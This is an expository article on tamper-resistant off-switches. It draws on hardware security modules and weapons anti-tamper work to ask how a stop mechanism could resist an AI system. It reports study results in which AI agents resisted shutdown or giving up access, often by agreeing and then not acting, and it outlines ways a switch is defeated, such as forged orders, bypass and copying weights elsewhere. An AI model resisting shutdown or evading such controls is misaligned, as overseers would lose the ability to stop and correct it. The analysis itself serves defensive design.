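# Off-switches that resist the system they are meant to stop: evidence from hardware security modules and weapons anti-tamper programs

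## Why an ordinary off-switch is not enough

An off-switch is a mechanism for stopping a system. It may deliver a command, withdraw a permission, or destroy something the system cannot run without. Most everyday off-switches, such as the red button beside an escalator or the cut-out on a lawnmower, guard against accidents. Their designers assume that nothing on the machine's side will work against the switch. Other devices have to work while a capable person is trying to defeat them. Banks keep cryptographic keys in sealed computers that erase the keys when someone opens the case, and military engineers put coded locks in nuclear weapons. Researchers and lawmakers now ask whether AI systems need switches of this sort, because an AI system, or the people who run it, may act to keep it running.

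An engineer guarding against accidents can estimate how often a part breaks, add a spare, and count on the two rarely breaking at the same time. An opponent can choose when to attack and disable both parts, so failure rates from ordinary use are of very little help to the designer. Anderson (2020), in *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of a standard textbook on security engineering, opens with a remark by the cryptographer Brian Gladman. He says it is fairly easy to build an encryption system that is secure when it works as intended and people use it correctly, but still very hard to build one that stays secure when somebody misuses it or "encourages" one of its parts to misbehave.

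Even a simple off-switch fails if nobody uses it. In February 2026 an escalator at a station near Boston caught a man by his clothing, and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. He died ten days later. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, places that escalator at one end of a range and AI agents (systems that act through software tools with little supervision) at the other. A train resists stopping only through its momentum, but a sufficiently capable agent can model its own stopping mechanism and act to defeat it. The law has often dealt with people who evade control, such as the Volkswagen staff who programmed diesel cars to cheat emissions tests, but the cars themselves were not trying to evade anything. The EU's AI Act requires that overseers be able to interrupt high-risk systems "through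 a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". Perez objects that such provisions rarely specify how to deal with a system that resists.

### Vaults, seals and alarms

*Physical Security Devices for Computer Subsystems*, a survey Weingart (2000) wrote at IBM, explains the basic terms of physical protection through everyday comparisons. It compares tamper resistance to a bank vault, where thick steel or some other tough material forces an attacker to bring tools and spend effort. The drawback is that if burglars work neatly and replace whatever material they removed, the owner may never learn of the loss.

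Tamper evidence, like a seal, leaves visible or measurable traces of an intrusion. For example, white paint can be made to bleed red when scratched. These traces do not stop an intruder, and they are useless unless someone is assigned to check for them.

The burglar alarm combines tamper detection, which senses an intrusion as it happens, with tamper response, the automatic action that follows. In a guarded building, the response can be a siren. A device alone in a stranger's workshop has no guards to call, so the response itself must stop the attacker, usually by erasing or destroying the secrets inside. Weingart recommends layering protections. For instance, a seal over an alarmed enclosure can reveal a slow attack at a routine audit, days before the attacker finishes.

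Zeroization means erasing keys and other secrets so that nobody can recover them. A hardware security module, or HSM, is a computer in a protected enclosure that stores and uses cryptographic keys and keeps them from anyone who opens it. Banks adopted HSMs to protect customers' PINs, partly from the banks' own employees. Anderson describes early models whose makers wired the key memory's power supply through switches in the lid. A crew that opened the box to change the batteries therefore erased the keys, and the bank's custodians had to reload them. HSMs are not sold as off-switches, but zeroization acts as one because a module without its keys cannot check a PIN.

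The US Defense Department uses the term "anti-tamper" for measures that make it harder to study, copy or alter the technology in its weapons. A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from being armed until somebody enters the right code. This reverses the usual default of an off-switch, such as an escalator's stop button, which leaves the machine running until somebody presses it.

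### Four ways to defeat a switch

Someone who wants a system to keep running can forge the authority to run it, just as a motorist can use a counterfeit inspection sticker to get an unsafe car past police who would otherwise take it off the road. The remedy is authentication. It has to cover orders to stop as well as permission to run, because saboteurs can use an off-switch that accepts orders from anyone. Perez reports a case in which an AI agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator's rights on the orders of a stranger who had changed a display name to match the owner's.

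A bypass goes around a lock or switch instead of operating it. A thief who hot-wires a car leaves the ignition lock intact, and a better lock would not have prevented the theft. Nuclear weapons designers therefore treat picking a lock and bypassing it as separate dangers.

An off-switch can fail even when the order is genuine and nobody has bypassed the switch, because the opponent has kept the command from arriving or the response from taking effect. A teenager who turns off the phone never gets the call to come home. A tenant who takes the battery out of a smoke alarm leaves it on the ceiling but unable to sound. The parents can get around the switched-off phone by making permission to stay out expire unless they renew it, so that silence means going home. Expiring permission doesn't help with the smoke alarm, because there the response itself has been disabled.

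Lastly, the system could move beyond the switch's reach. Weingart mentions thieves who used towing chains and four-wheel-drive vehicles to steal whole cash machines, which let them work on the steel in private and without hurry. For an AI system, the nearest equivalent is a copy of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on hardware the switch does not control.

A designer has to deal with each of these problems separately. A flawless code does not prevent someone from bypassing the switch, and even a switch that nobody can bypass cannot stop a system that is running somewhere else.

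### Who the opponent is

The classic opponent is an outsider who holds the device, such as a thief, a rival firm or an army that has captured a weapon. The outsider may also be the lawful owner. Much of the protection in today's smartcards developed during a long fight between pay-TV companies and pirates who cloned subscribers' cards. Printer makers have fought a similar battle with independent cartridge sellers, with both sides acting lawfully. Such an opponent has physical access, tools and as much time as the work takes, but doesn't know the design at the start and may get only one attempt if the device erases itself. Outsiders vary enormously in skill and money, and IBM's engineers long ago sorted attackers into classes on that basis.

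Anderson singles out the maintenance engineer as the difficult opponent. An engineer has a legitimate reason to open the machine, knows which parts are sensors, and will return. In principle, the engineer could disable the sensors on one visit and extract the keys on the next. The bank can send a guard along, but someone on the minimum wage cannot judge whether a specialist should be using one tool or another. To prevent this attack, by about 2000 the better manufacturers had separated the batteries and other serviceable parts from the core that held the sensors and key memory. They sealed the core in a hard block of epoxy, so that routine maintenance gave nobody a reason to open it.

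The third opponent is the system that the switch is supposed to stop. An AI model usually cannot cut a wire or carry a computer out of the building. Perez adds that a model can act only through a conventional program that executes its output. If the model outputs a request to send an email, the program with access to the account sends it. Whoever controls that program can revoke a credential or sever a connection, whatever the model produces.

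This limit depends on what permissions the program has. An agent with network access, broad credentials and the ability to run code can affect many systems, possibly including the one meant to shut it down. It is also present the whole time, while the engineer has to wait for the next appointment. An agent that writes reports and messages can influence the staff who decide whether to stop it, and Perez warns that it can corrupt the evidence they use. Control may also be split among a model developer, a cloud company and a customer, in which case halting one part can leave the activity running in another.

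These opponents can work together. A company or government that wants to keep its model running owns the accelerators (the chips that run AI computations), employs the engineers, and can provide people to do any physical work the software can't.

### An alarm that points the other way

HSM designers trust the software inside the enclosure because it is the bank's own program, doing the bank's work. The sensors protect that software and its keys from outsiders. When a sensor trips, the module erases the keys, which inconveniences the owner but keeps the intruder from getting them.

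An AI off-switch may have to work against the software running inside the device. That software doesn't need to break the enclosure, so a sensor that detects drilling would not be triggered. The main aim is also to stop an activity rather than protect a secret, and erasing a key does that only if the system cannot run without the key. If the shutdown code runs on the same processor and with the same permissions as the software it should stop, that software may be able to alter the code.

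The experience of HSM makers therefore applies almost directly when a switch must resist people with tools, including an owner who refuses to switch off a data center. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists anti-tamper hardware among the unsolved problems, along with enforcing restrictions on how people use computing power. The lesson is narrower when the switch must resist the software itself, and it is that the switch should be somewhere the software cannot change. Perez reaches the same position from a legal perspective, arguing that instructions and training cannot reliably enforce a stop and that it must rest on controls the agent cannot alter, disable or circumvent.

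Another line of research tries to remove the conflict altogether. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) defines the problem as designing agents that shut down on request in the relevant circumstances, do not try to prevent the request, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. If someone solved this problem, an ordinary switch might be enough. A resistant switch is meant for cases where the problem is unsolved or nobody can tell whether it has been solved.

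### Whether AI systems resist

That is the situation today. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) on December 2, 2026, states that "alignment is not solved", meaning that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will behave as intended. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), reports that many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

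*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent measurement of resistance itself. The Carnegie Mellon team put 15 models through 142 simulated situations in which a person hands an agent a decision about the agent itself, such as accepting shutdown, giving up access or briefing a replacement. The team counted any behavior that prevented, delayed or reversed the change as self-preservation, whatever the motive. Self-preservation occurred in 26.4% of 6,944 episodes, and in 70% of those the person never got the outcome they needed. Rates ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Requests to give up access or computing power drew the most resistance, at 69%, while requests to accept shutdown ranked near the middle.

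These figures do not establish that the agents have a survival instinct. Agents cited their own fate in 37% of the self-preservation cases, their task in 30% and other people in 19%. When the researchers asked a coding agent to uninstall itself and delete its memory, it resisted in 10% of episodes. It resisted in 54% when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes, which a conscientious employee might also have hesitated to delete. The count also includes mild protests that ended in compliance. The people in these tests were simulated and stopped responding once they had handed over the decision, whereas a real supervisor might have pushed back.

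Researchers disagree about how much can be concluded from such evidence. The theoretical argument for expecting resistance is that continuing to run helps with almost any goal. Thorstad replies that an agent may have many goals at once, including respect for what people want, and that its behavior can't be inferred without specifying those goals and their weights. Thorstad also denies that resistance in some situations is good evidence that an agent would resist where its actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. Perez, who takes the danger more seriously, concedes that no real-world base rates exist. Perez cites a benchmark of realistic, benign scenarios in which resisting shutdown was among the less common forms of misalignment, at roughly 16%.

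Thorstad's objection counts more against confident predictions of catastrophe than against building better switches, which requires a much weaker premise. Similarly, banks buy HSMs without proof that most maintenance engineers are thieves.

One result in *SurvAIval* is directly relevant to off-switch design. When the agent had to carry out the unwelcome step itself, 82% of the self-preservation cases blocked the step, mostly because the agent agreed and then did not act. When the step was already scheduled and would happen unless the agent interfered, self-preservation was slightly more common but blocked the step in fewer than half of those cases.

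## How a device detects that it is being opened

A circuit inside an HSM's enclosure reads a sensor and triggers key erasure if the reading differs too much from its expected value. The designer has to decide years in advance which physical changes count as an attack and how much change to tolerate. The alarm also has to work when somebody has damaged the wiring that carries it.

### From a reading to an alarm

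The simplest sensor is a loop of wire. Thales' *Hardware Reference*, the manual for an HSM that plugs into a host computer, describes two posts to which the owner can connect an external detector. If the circuit between the posts opens, so that current can no longer flow, the module registers tampering. Cutting the wire or unplugging the detector also opens the circuit, so these crude attempts to disable the alarm trigger it.

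A loop is either open or closed, so its state is easy to check. Finer sensors produce a number, such as the resistance of a conductor run back and forth around the enclosure, or the capacitance between two sets of crossed conductors (how much charge they hold at a given voltage). Both measurements drift with temperature and fluctuate with electrical noise, so the circuit needs a stored reference and a threshold, which is the largest allowed departure from that reference.

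The alarm then has to travel from the sensor circuit to whatever holds the secrets. *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (Immler, Obermaier et al., 2019) describes a cover that uses two independent signals. One is an ordinary alarm line, and the other is a heartbeat, a train of pulses whose frequency changes at random and which the protected computer has to follow. Cutting the heartbeat's line stops the pulses and so raises the alarm, much as a permission expires when it isn't renewed.

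### From lid switches to a printed mesh

The lid switches of the earliest HSMs could not detect attackers who cut through the casing, so makers added photocells and tilt switches. These still monitored only particular spots. Makers then developed sensors that covered the whole surface, and IBM's products show how these evolved.

In the mid-1980s, IBM engineers built a system called µABYSS. They wound loops of nichrome wire, about as thick as a human hair, loosely around the device and set it all in epoxy. Anyone milling or etching a way in was supposed to break the wire, which would erase the keys. But because wire and epoxy are very different materials, a patient attacker can remove the epoxy and leave the wire whole. *Tamper Resistance* cites a 2018 demonstration in which the Cambridge researcher Sergei Skorobogatov exposed a working, battery-powered chip protected this way inside a commercial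 login token.

IBM's next major product, the 4753, replaced the wire with a membrane carrying a pattern of conductive ink. The membrane was surrounded by a more durable material of similar chemistry, so that whatever removed the covering would probably ruin the ink as well. The 4758, the leading commercial module of the early 2000s, used a urethane sheet with four overlapping zigzag conductors doped into it. The compound around the sheet was so similar to it that an attacker cutting inward had trouble finding the conductors, let alone connecting to them. Inside the membrane, a solid aluminum shield blocked stray radio signals that might reveal the keys. A slot cut in the shield would act as an antenna, so the shield was placed where an attacker would have to go through the membrane to reach it.

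Anderson and his students at Cambridge put a lot of effort into attacking the 4758 between 2000 and 2005 but, as he writes in *Tamper Resistance*, they "never figured out how to attack the hardware". The group had both skill and motivation, since it did find ways to extract keys and PINs through the module's permitted software commands. Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Tamper Radio*, likewise knew of no public case of a successful real-world attack on a state-of-the-art HSM. This is weaker evidence, because thieves and intelligence agencies have little reason to publish, and manufacturers keep most details of their enclosures secret.

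Immler and colleagues examined a successor, the 4765. Its envelope, made by the materials company Gore, has printed tracks on four layers, with no more than 300 micrometers between tracks on the most sensitive layer. The layout varies from device to device, so what an attacker learns by opening one module is harder to reuse on another. A competing module from HP Atalla used much simpler parts. Prying apart its two tightly held covers opened electrical contacts, and its mesh had tracks a millimeter wide. Gore's type of envelope has since gone out of production. Even an effective protection can disappear for commercial reasons if it depends on one supplier's specialized process.

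The spacing of the tracks determines the smallest hole that a mesh is certain to detect. If tracks and gaps are both 100 micrometers wide, a hole 300 micrometers across must sever at least one track wherever it is drilled. A smaller hole might pass between two tracks or only nick one. Immler and colleagues point out that an intruder who has made a hole still has to reach the right chip through it and defeat any protections that chip has. They judge that an attack would need several such holes, or one between 3 and 6 millimeters wide.

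Chip makers have put the same idea on the silicon itself. In 1995 the manufacturer STM added a zigzag sensor line to the top metal layer of a smartcard chip, and the chip overwrote its keys if it found the line broken or shorted. The check ran only when the card had power, so an unpowered chip was unguarded. The line also covered only one face of the chip, and Staat and colleagues cite work from 2013 in which researchers got around chips' tamper detection from the back. *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, 2026) reported in November that AMD is building protection for the back of the chip into the silicon.

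### Cold, light, voltage and radiation

Cooling a module can defeat the erasure without triggering the mesh. Memory chips hold their contents longer after losing power when they are very cold, which could give a thief time to recover the keys. Better modules have a temperature alarm and treat extreme cold as an attack. Some also have a radiation alarm, because ionizing radiation can fix the contents of memory in place.

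Light is the easiest of these conditions to interpret, because the inside of a sealed module is dark and any light suggests a hole. Supply voltage is harder, since a sudden change may come from someone trying to cause processor errors or from a storm affecting the power grid. IBM's 4767, a later module in the same line, monitors voltage and temperature in addition to its mesh.

A slow clock makes a smartcard's internal signals easier to observe, so card makers added circuits that reset the card when the clock ran too slowly. But cheap card readers supplied clock signals that fluctuated widely whenever a card powered up, which caused many false alarms. Card makers eventually put a clock inside the card. This worked better than any choice of threshold could have, because legitimate readers and attackers produced much the same signal.

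### What the battery costs

A module on a shelf or in a truck has no external power, and that is when a thief is most likely to be alone with it. For decades, designers solved this with a battery that powers both the sensors and the volatile memory holding the keys. The great advantage of a battery is that the module responds to tampering at once, even if the host computer has been off for a year.

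Obermaier and Immler (2018) argue in *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures* that the battery also weakens detection, because a sensitive measurement needs more power than a long-lasting battery can supply. Thales expects the battery in its plug-in module to last ten years. Over that time, a hypothetical one-ampere-hour battery could continuously deliver about 11 microamperes. That is enough to check that a loop is still closed, but not to measure tiny changes in capacitance around the clock. Battery-backed designs therefore tend to use a continuous but fairly crude check, although a finer one would catch smaller intrusions.

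A second drawback is the battery's limited life. Once the battery is empty, the keys are gone and nobody can be sure that the enclosure is still intact. One of Thales's backup modules treats removing or exhausting the battery as a tamper event, and it has no low-battery indicator. According to Thales's *Backup HSM Installation, Storage, and Maintenance*, the voltage stays constant until the very end of the battery's life and then drops steeply, so a voltage reading would give little warning. The loss is mild in this case because the module rebuilds the deleted key from stored portions when the owner replaces the battery and logs in again.

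Shipping causes the most trouble for tamper sensors. The manufacturer has to arm them at the factory, because otherwise a thief or spy could open the module undetected on its way to the customer. The armed module is then exposed to heat, cold and vibration that it would not face in a server room. IBM specified the 4765 for operation between 10 and 35 °C, and a delivery van can get colder than that in winter. Immler and colleagues report that suppliers typically send such modules by priority shipping in insulated boxes with gel packs.

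### Enclosures that supply their own key

A physical unclonable function, or PUF, removes the need for a battery by deriving the key from the enclosure itself. Manufacturing leaves small, measurable differences between enclosures. A device that computes its key from these measurements each time it starts has no stored key for a thief to find while the power is off. Damage to the enclosure changes the measurements and so destroys the key, without the need for an alarm.

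Immler and colleagues built such a cover, 14 centimeters square, from ordinary flexible circuit board. It contains two layers of 16 electrodes each, which cross at 256 places. At the factory, the device measures the capacitances at those crossings, derives a key from them, encrypts its sensitive data with the key and then discards it. The device keeps helper data to correct small errors in later measurements. At each start, the circuit first checks for broken or shorted electrodes. It then measures the capacitances again, reconstructs the key and decrypts the data. After that, the same electrodes act as a conventional tamper sensor, because the secrets are now in working memory and an intrusion has to trigger their erasure.

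*The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues, 2022) draws on measurements of 50 wrap-around envelopes and 115 covers of this type. The circuit cancels variations that affect a whole sheet by recording differences between neighboring crossings, which leaves 128 values per enclosure. An envelope's values contain at most an estimated 560 bits of entropy, or unpredictability to someone who has not measured that envelope. A hole 300 micrometers wide destroys two electrodes and removes about 80 of those bits.

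The values followed a bell curve in both kinds of enclosure. Most of the detailed analysis used the covers, for which there was more data. Values from different covers had a standard deviation of 30 femtofarads (a femtofarad is a millionth of a billionth of a farad), while repeated measurements of a single cover varied by only 1.7. The fingerprint is therefore about eighteen times larger than the electrical noise, a comfortable margin.

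Heating a cover from 20 to 60 °C shifted individual capacitance values by as much as 20 femtofarads, even after a correction for shifts shared by entire groups of values. The device has to correct errors of that size so that its owner can still get the key when the server room is warm. But drilling also causes errors, and a step that can correct the errors caused by heat might correct those too and give the intruder the key.

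Garb and colleagues borrowed a technique from communications, the wiretap code, which lets a receiver with a slightly noisy line recover a message while an eavesdropper with a noisier line cannot. They treated normal operation as the slightly noisy line and a drilled enclosure as the noisier one. In simulations based on the cover data, a secret of 306 bits kept 100 bits of security after a drilling attack, so an intruder would still face about 2^100 possibilities, far too many to try. The result is promising, but the researchers did not test it by drilling a finished product. Their measurements also stopped at 60 °C, whereas HP Atalla's module does not raise a temperature alarm until 100 °C. A PUF enclosure for such a module would have to work at temperatures nobody had measured.

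Unlike battery-backed enclosures, PUF enclosures do not monitor for intrusion while the power is off, so an intruder can work undisturbed as long as any damage leaves the key unchanged. An intruder could also target the circuit that reads the enclosure, because the raw measurements pass through it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of ways to build enforceable limits into AI chips, suggests placing the circuit's wires where nobody can reach them without first destroying the PUF.

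*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) recommends exploring PUFs for AI hardware as a way to do without the battery. This would suit an off-switch, because a machine that cannot start without an intact enclosure does not depend on an alarm getting through. Garb, Obermaier and Ferres published FORTRESS, a design for a complete PUF-based HSM that covers shipment and the creation of new keys during the device's life, but they described the architecture of such modules as still an open issue.

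### Radio waves inside a server

Meshes suit a module the size of a hand, but wrapping a whole server in one would be expensive, and technicians could not open the server and close it again. Staat and colleagues instead tried filling the case with radio waves. A metal case reflects the waves many times before they fade, so the signal at a receiving antenna depends on the position of nearly everything inside and changes when a foreign object enters.

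The team put two antennas in a case and measured the strength of the signal between them at 500 frequencies from 2 to 9 gigahertz. For each frequency they compared the present strength *a* with the reference strength *b* using the formula

*d* = 1 − 2*ab* / (*a*² + *b*²).

*d* is 0 when *a* and *b* are equal and approaches 1 as they diverge. It is 0.2 if the signal has doubled and less than 0.005 if the signal has risen by a tenth. Averaging *d* over all frequencies gives a single number to compare with the threshold. Because *d* depends only on the ratio of *a* to *b*, a weak frequency counts as much as a strong one.

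A robot then simulated attacks by lowering metal needles through small holes pre-drilled in the lid. In an empty aluminum box, the system could detect a needle only 0.1 millimeters thick once it was 16 millimeters inside. Detecting needles was much harder in a running server, because its fans turn, its processors heat and cool, and its parts absorb some of the radio energy. The researchers therefore first took 300 readings of the untouched server under varying workloads, then ignored the 30% of frequencies that fluctuated most. This calibration needs no examples of attacks, so a manufacturer could do it for every server without damaging any.

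Over the next ten days, the robot repeatedly inserted a needle 1 millimeter thick to a depth of 40 millimeters at 117 positions, while the server alternated between idling and full load. The alarm threshold was set so that no reading of the untouched server would have triggered it. The system detected the needle at 114 to 116 positions with a professional laboratory instrument, and at 90 to 108 with radio chips that cost less than five dollars each.

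These are good results for two antennas, but they apply only to the part of the server that the antennas covered well. The team could lower a needle at 170 positions, and roughly 50 of them were in a region where the signal barely responded. Sensitivity was also poor close to the walls of the case. More antennas might fix the first problem, while the second may require rearranging the server. The tests used only metal needles, as *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* also notes, and nobody tried to defeat the system using knowledge of how it worked. The radio system also still needs a battery. Staat and colleagues say that it must treat even a brief loss of power as a breach, since someone could have tampered with the monitor while it was off.

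### False alarms and missed alarms

A lower sensor threshold catches smaller intrusions but also destroys more devices that are not under attack. *Tamper Resistance* ranks temperature as the worst source of false alarms, ahead of vibration, power surges and electromagnetic interference. Aircraft holds can get as cold as −40 °C, so a module that destroys itself when frozen cannot reliably travel by air. Anderson's group bought crypto modules on eBay that did not work when they arrived, presumably for this reason. Military equipment must survive from −55 to +155 °C, so its makers cannot treat cold as a sign of attack.

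Suppose a company operates 100,000 devices, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of a false alarm that destroys it. The expected loss is 100,000 × 0.001 = 100 devices a year, or about 500 over five years. If thieves attack five devices in a year and the sensors detect all five attacks, 100 of the year's 105 alarms are false. Staff will soon expect any alarm to be a fault, so they could dismiss a real attack, including one by a colleague.

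A yearly false-alarm rate of 0.1% is very demanding for the sensor. The laboratory version of the Anti-Tamper Radio took a quarter of a second per reading and averaged ten readings. A device built the same way would make a decision every 2.5 seconds, or 12.6 million times a year. To stay within 0.1%, it could raise only one false alarm in about 12.6 billion decisions, assuming the errors are independent.

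Ten days on one server cannot establish a rate like that. The researchers also chose the threshold so that the experiment would show no false alarms. Even with a threshold fixed in advance, ten days without a false alarm would rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates above roughly one every three days. Evidence about rare false alarms has to come from large fleets over long periods, and manufacturers have not published much of it.

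Adding sensors makes an attack easier to detect but can also cause more false alarms. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* recommends a network of sensors that can each trigger the response independently, so that an attacker has no single point to disable. But with ten such sensors, each with an annual false-alarm rate of 0.1%, false alarms would destroy about 1,000 of the 100,000 devices every year. The company could instead require two sensors to agree, which would make false alarms much rarer but allow an attacker who has disabled all but one of the sensors to go undetected.

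False alarms are not fully independent, because a cold cargo hold affects every module in the shipment and a failed air conditioner affects every module in the room. A fleet that loses an average of 100 devices a year to false alarms may lose three in most years and several hundred in one bad week. A bank therefore has reason to keep spare modules in another city. If the off-switch controls something people depend on, the bad week may matter more than the average, and the designer might reasonably prefer an alarm that halts the device until an inspector has seen it over one that destroys it.

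### The nShield findings of 2025

In 2025 researchers at Google reported that they could get into the chassis of the nShield Connect, a network appliance sold by Entrust that contains an HSM card. NIST's *CVE-2025-59703 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, states that someone with physical access to any of three nShield models could reach the internal components without leaving tamper evidence. A second entry, *CVE-2025-59696 Detail*, reports that such a person could also change or erase the appliance's record of tamper events. A third, *CVE 2025 59702*, adds that a person with elevated privileges could falsify those events.

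Entrust's *Understanding the nShield Connect Appliance Security Advisory* (2025) confirms that the testers found a way into the appliance but says they reached neither the HSM card nor the keys on it. The attack requires time and physical access, and Entrust knows of no customer who has suffered one. The company says its appliances belong in physically secure rooms, and it has issued a software update. The European vulnerability database GCVE (2025) lists the opening of the chassis as fixed in versions 13.6.12 and 13.9.0, although software can only protect what is inside the metal case and cannot by itself make the case harder to open cleanly.

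CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, gives the same database entry a severity score of 9.1 out of 10. That score assumes an attack over a network, but the entry describes an attacker who is physically at the machine, so the score probably overstates the danger. Entrust and Google agree that the outer boundary failed and the inner one held.

Whether that is enough depends on what the owner needs the outer boundary for. A bank that cares only about its keys can install the update and carry on. But an inspector who visits every few months and relies on the seal and the event log to learn whether anyone has been inside since the last visit could have found both in order after an intrusion. The intruder would then have had at least until the following visit to work on the card.

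## How the response destroys what the device needs

People carrying secret codes once had to destroy them by hand. Navies weighted their codebooks so they would sink when thrown overboard, and the Russians printed one-time pads (single-use pages of key material) on cellulose nitrate, which burns furiously. According to *Tamper Resistance*, enemies still often captured key material in surprise attacks, so designers built cipher machines that erased their key settings when somebody opened the case. An HSM does the same electronically. It has to finish before the intruder can read the memory, possibly while running on battery power and after a drill has entered the case.

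### From the alarm to the erasure

HSM designers keep the most important secrets in volatile memory, which holds data reliably only while it has power. According to Staat and colleagues, Amazon says that the HSMs behind its key management service keep all key material in such memory and erase it immediately when they detect physical tampering. IBM's 4758 had two battery-backed memories, and tampering erased both. Its operating system managed one, and a small separate processor guarded the other, which held the secrets of IBM's own firmware.

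The tamper response in the 4758 did not depend on the main processor. Dyer, Lindemann and colleagues (2001) explain in *Building the IBM 4758 Secure Coprocessor* that the card erased its secrets in hardware because software would have been too slow and unreliable. A processor may be busy or may have crashed. However, the hardware response needed a well-sealed package, which trapped heat and so limited how fast the components inside could run.

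In the radio-based system that Staat's team tested, the monitor alerts the protected server to tampering, and the server deletes its own confidential data. This is reasonable against a person probing the hardware with a needle, but it would be a poor design for an off-switch aimed at the server's software, because that software would have to carry out its own shutdown.

Weingart describes two ways to erase the memory. The simpler one is to cut its power and drain the remaining charge with a "crowbar" circuit, which connects the memory's supply pin almost directly to ground. The other is to overwrite the memory several times, usually with all zeros and then all ones. Government specifications favored overwriting when Weingart wrote in 2000, but it needs dependable power during an attack. Weingart knew of no proof that overwriting with random data was more thorough than using zeros and ones,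 and generating random data would take extra time.

Some abnormal conditions call for a milder response. If the supply voltage drops the way it does when someone switches the machine off, Weingart recommends stopping the processor without erasing the secrets. But if the temperature leaves the safe range, the module should erase its critical data and stop operating.

### What the standards require

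FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, applies the requirements in the 2012 edition of an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790 (Federal Register, 2019). Its predecessor contained its own requirements. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025), the third edition of ISO/IEC 19790, replaces the 2012 text, rewords and rearranges the requirements, and covers zeroization in clause 7.9.7. But FIPS 140-3 still names the 2012 edition, and NIST, the US standards agency, advises readers to check that their copy includes corrections from 2015. A manufacturer that buys only the 2025 edition may therefore be working from the wrong text.

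*Tidying Up*, a company blog post about erasing memory that can be programmed only once, summarizes the FIPS 140-3 rules on zeroization as four requirements. The module must overwrite its secrets with zeros, ones or random data, and treat the erased values as inaccessible. It must also erase checksums and similar values computed from the secrets, and indicate to the user that the erasure is complete.

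How these rules apply to a certified product depends on which of the standard's four security levels it meets. Staat and colleagues note that the standard calls for modules to detect physical attacks and respond by zeroization only from the third level up. At the lowest level, erasure may be a procedure that a person carries out. In September 2025, NIST removed such procedures from its guidance on the completion signal because the requirement for that signal does not cover them, according to its *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements*, a log of changes to the official guidance. A FIPS 140-3 certificate alone therefore doesn't show that a product erases anything when opened.

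An attacker might cut the power halfway through an erasure, so the owner needs more than a status light to confirm that it finished. Microchip's *Zeroization Flow* describes a chip that checks a flag each time it starts. If the flag shows an unfinished erasure, the chip restarts or resumes it. The chip scrubs its permanent memories and verifies the result, repeating both steps until the verification succeeds, and only then clears the flag. The owner can then send the chip a challenge and receive a certificate specific to that challenge, so nobody can substitute an old certificate or one from another chip.

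The certificate is useful to an owner retiring equipment, or to an inspector who needs proof that a device no longer holds its keys. It is less useful after a theft, when the owner has no way to send the challenge. It also covers only the chip that produced it, and copies of the secrets may exist elsewhere.

### One key for a terabyte

Most devices hold far more data than fits in battery-backed memory. The rest usually goes into flash memory or onto a disk, which keep their contents without power. Dyer and colleagues warn that no tamper-responding hardware can guarantee enough power to erase flash during an attack. Anything stored there is open to an intruder willing to destroy the module to read it.

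Designers solve this with a key hierarchy. The module encrypts the data *D* with a data key *K*, encrypts *K* with a master key *M*, and stores the two results:

*C* = Enc(*K*, *D*) and *W* = Enc(*M*, *K*).

The encrypted data *C* and the encrypted key *W* can sit in ordinary storage, but the master key *M* needs the protected memory. To read the data *D*, the module uses *M* to recover the data key *K* from *W*, then uses *K* to decrypt *C*. Once it has erased *M*, it can no longer recover *K* or *D*.

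*Building a high-performance, programmable secure coprocessor* (Smith and Weingart, 1999) describes how the 4758 kept keys in battery-backed memory and encrypted data in flash. It could also store encrypted data outside the enclosure, on the host computer's disk. IBM has kept this approach in its 4770 module, whose firmware stores most of its sensitive state in encrypted form on the host, according to the module's security policy (IBM, 2023). Cryptech, an open HSM design, keeps the master key in its own small memory, with a separate tamper circuit to erase it.

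The saving in time is enormous. Suppose a disk holds one terabyte (10¹² bytes) and can write 500 megabytes per second. Overwriting all of it once takes

10¹² / (5 × 10⁸) = 2,000 seconds,

or about 33 minutes. A 256-bit key occupies 32 bytes, and writing 32 bytes at the same speed takes 64 billionths of a second. Real circuits need longer than that to react, but even if the erasure took a full millisecond, it would be two million times faster than overwriting the disk.

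Erasing the key also uses almost no energy, far less than overwriting the disk. A disk drawing 5 watts for 2,000 seconds uses about 2.8 watt-hours. A one-ampere-hour battery at 3 volts holds about 3 watt-hours when new, so a single pass over the disk would nearly empty it, even if it could deliver the necessary current.

An intruder who then takes the disk has a terabyte of encrypted data and 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, possible keys to try. But the data are still there, so the protection lasts only as long as nobody finds a weakness in the cipher.

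### When erasing the key is not enough

Erasing the master key makes the data inaccessible only if no other copy of the key exists. Most owners want a copy, because without one, a false alarm could make them lose everything they had encrypted. Cryptech's design includes a connection for smartcards or other devices that back up the master key. The Thales backup module also allows recovery, by rebuilding its deleted key from stored portions.

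A bank can sensibly keep a backup of the key in a safe, since a thief who steals the module still won't have the backup. The same backup would defeat an off-switch meant to work against the owner. A company that wanted to keep running a forbidden system would reload the key and resume, perhaps within an afternoon. The designer of such a switch has to decide who may hold the spare key, because the circuits inside the enclosure can't determine that.

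The key must also have been secret to begin with. If a manufacturer loaded the same key into every module, an intruder who extracted it from one could use it on all of them, and erasing it from the others would achieve nothing. Each 4758 therefore generated its own initial secret in the factory from a hardware source of randomness. Dyer and colleagues add that breaking into a few cards would reveal none of the secrets in the rest.

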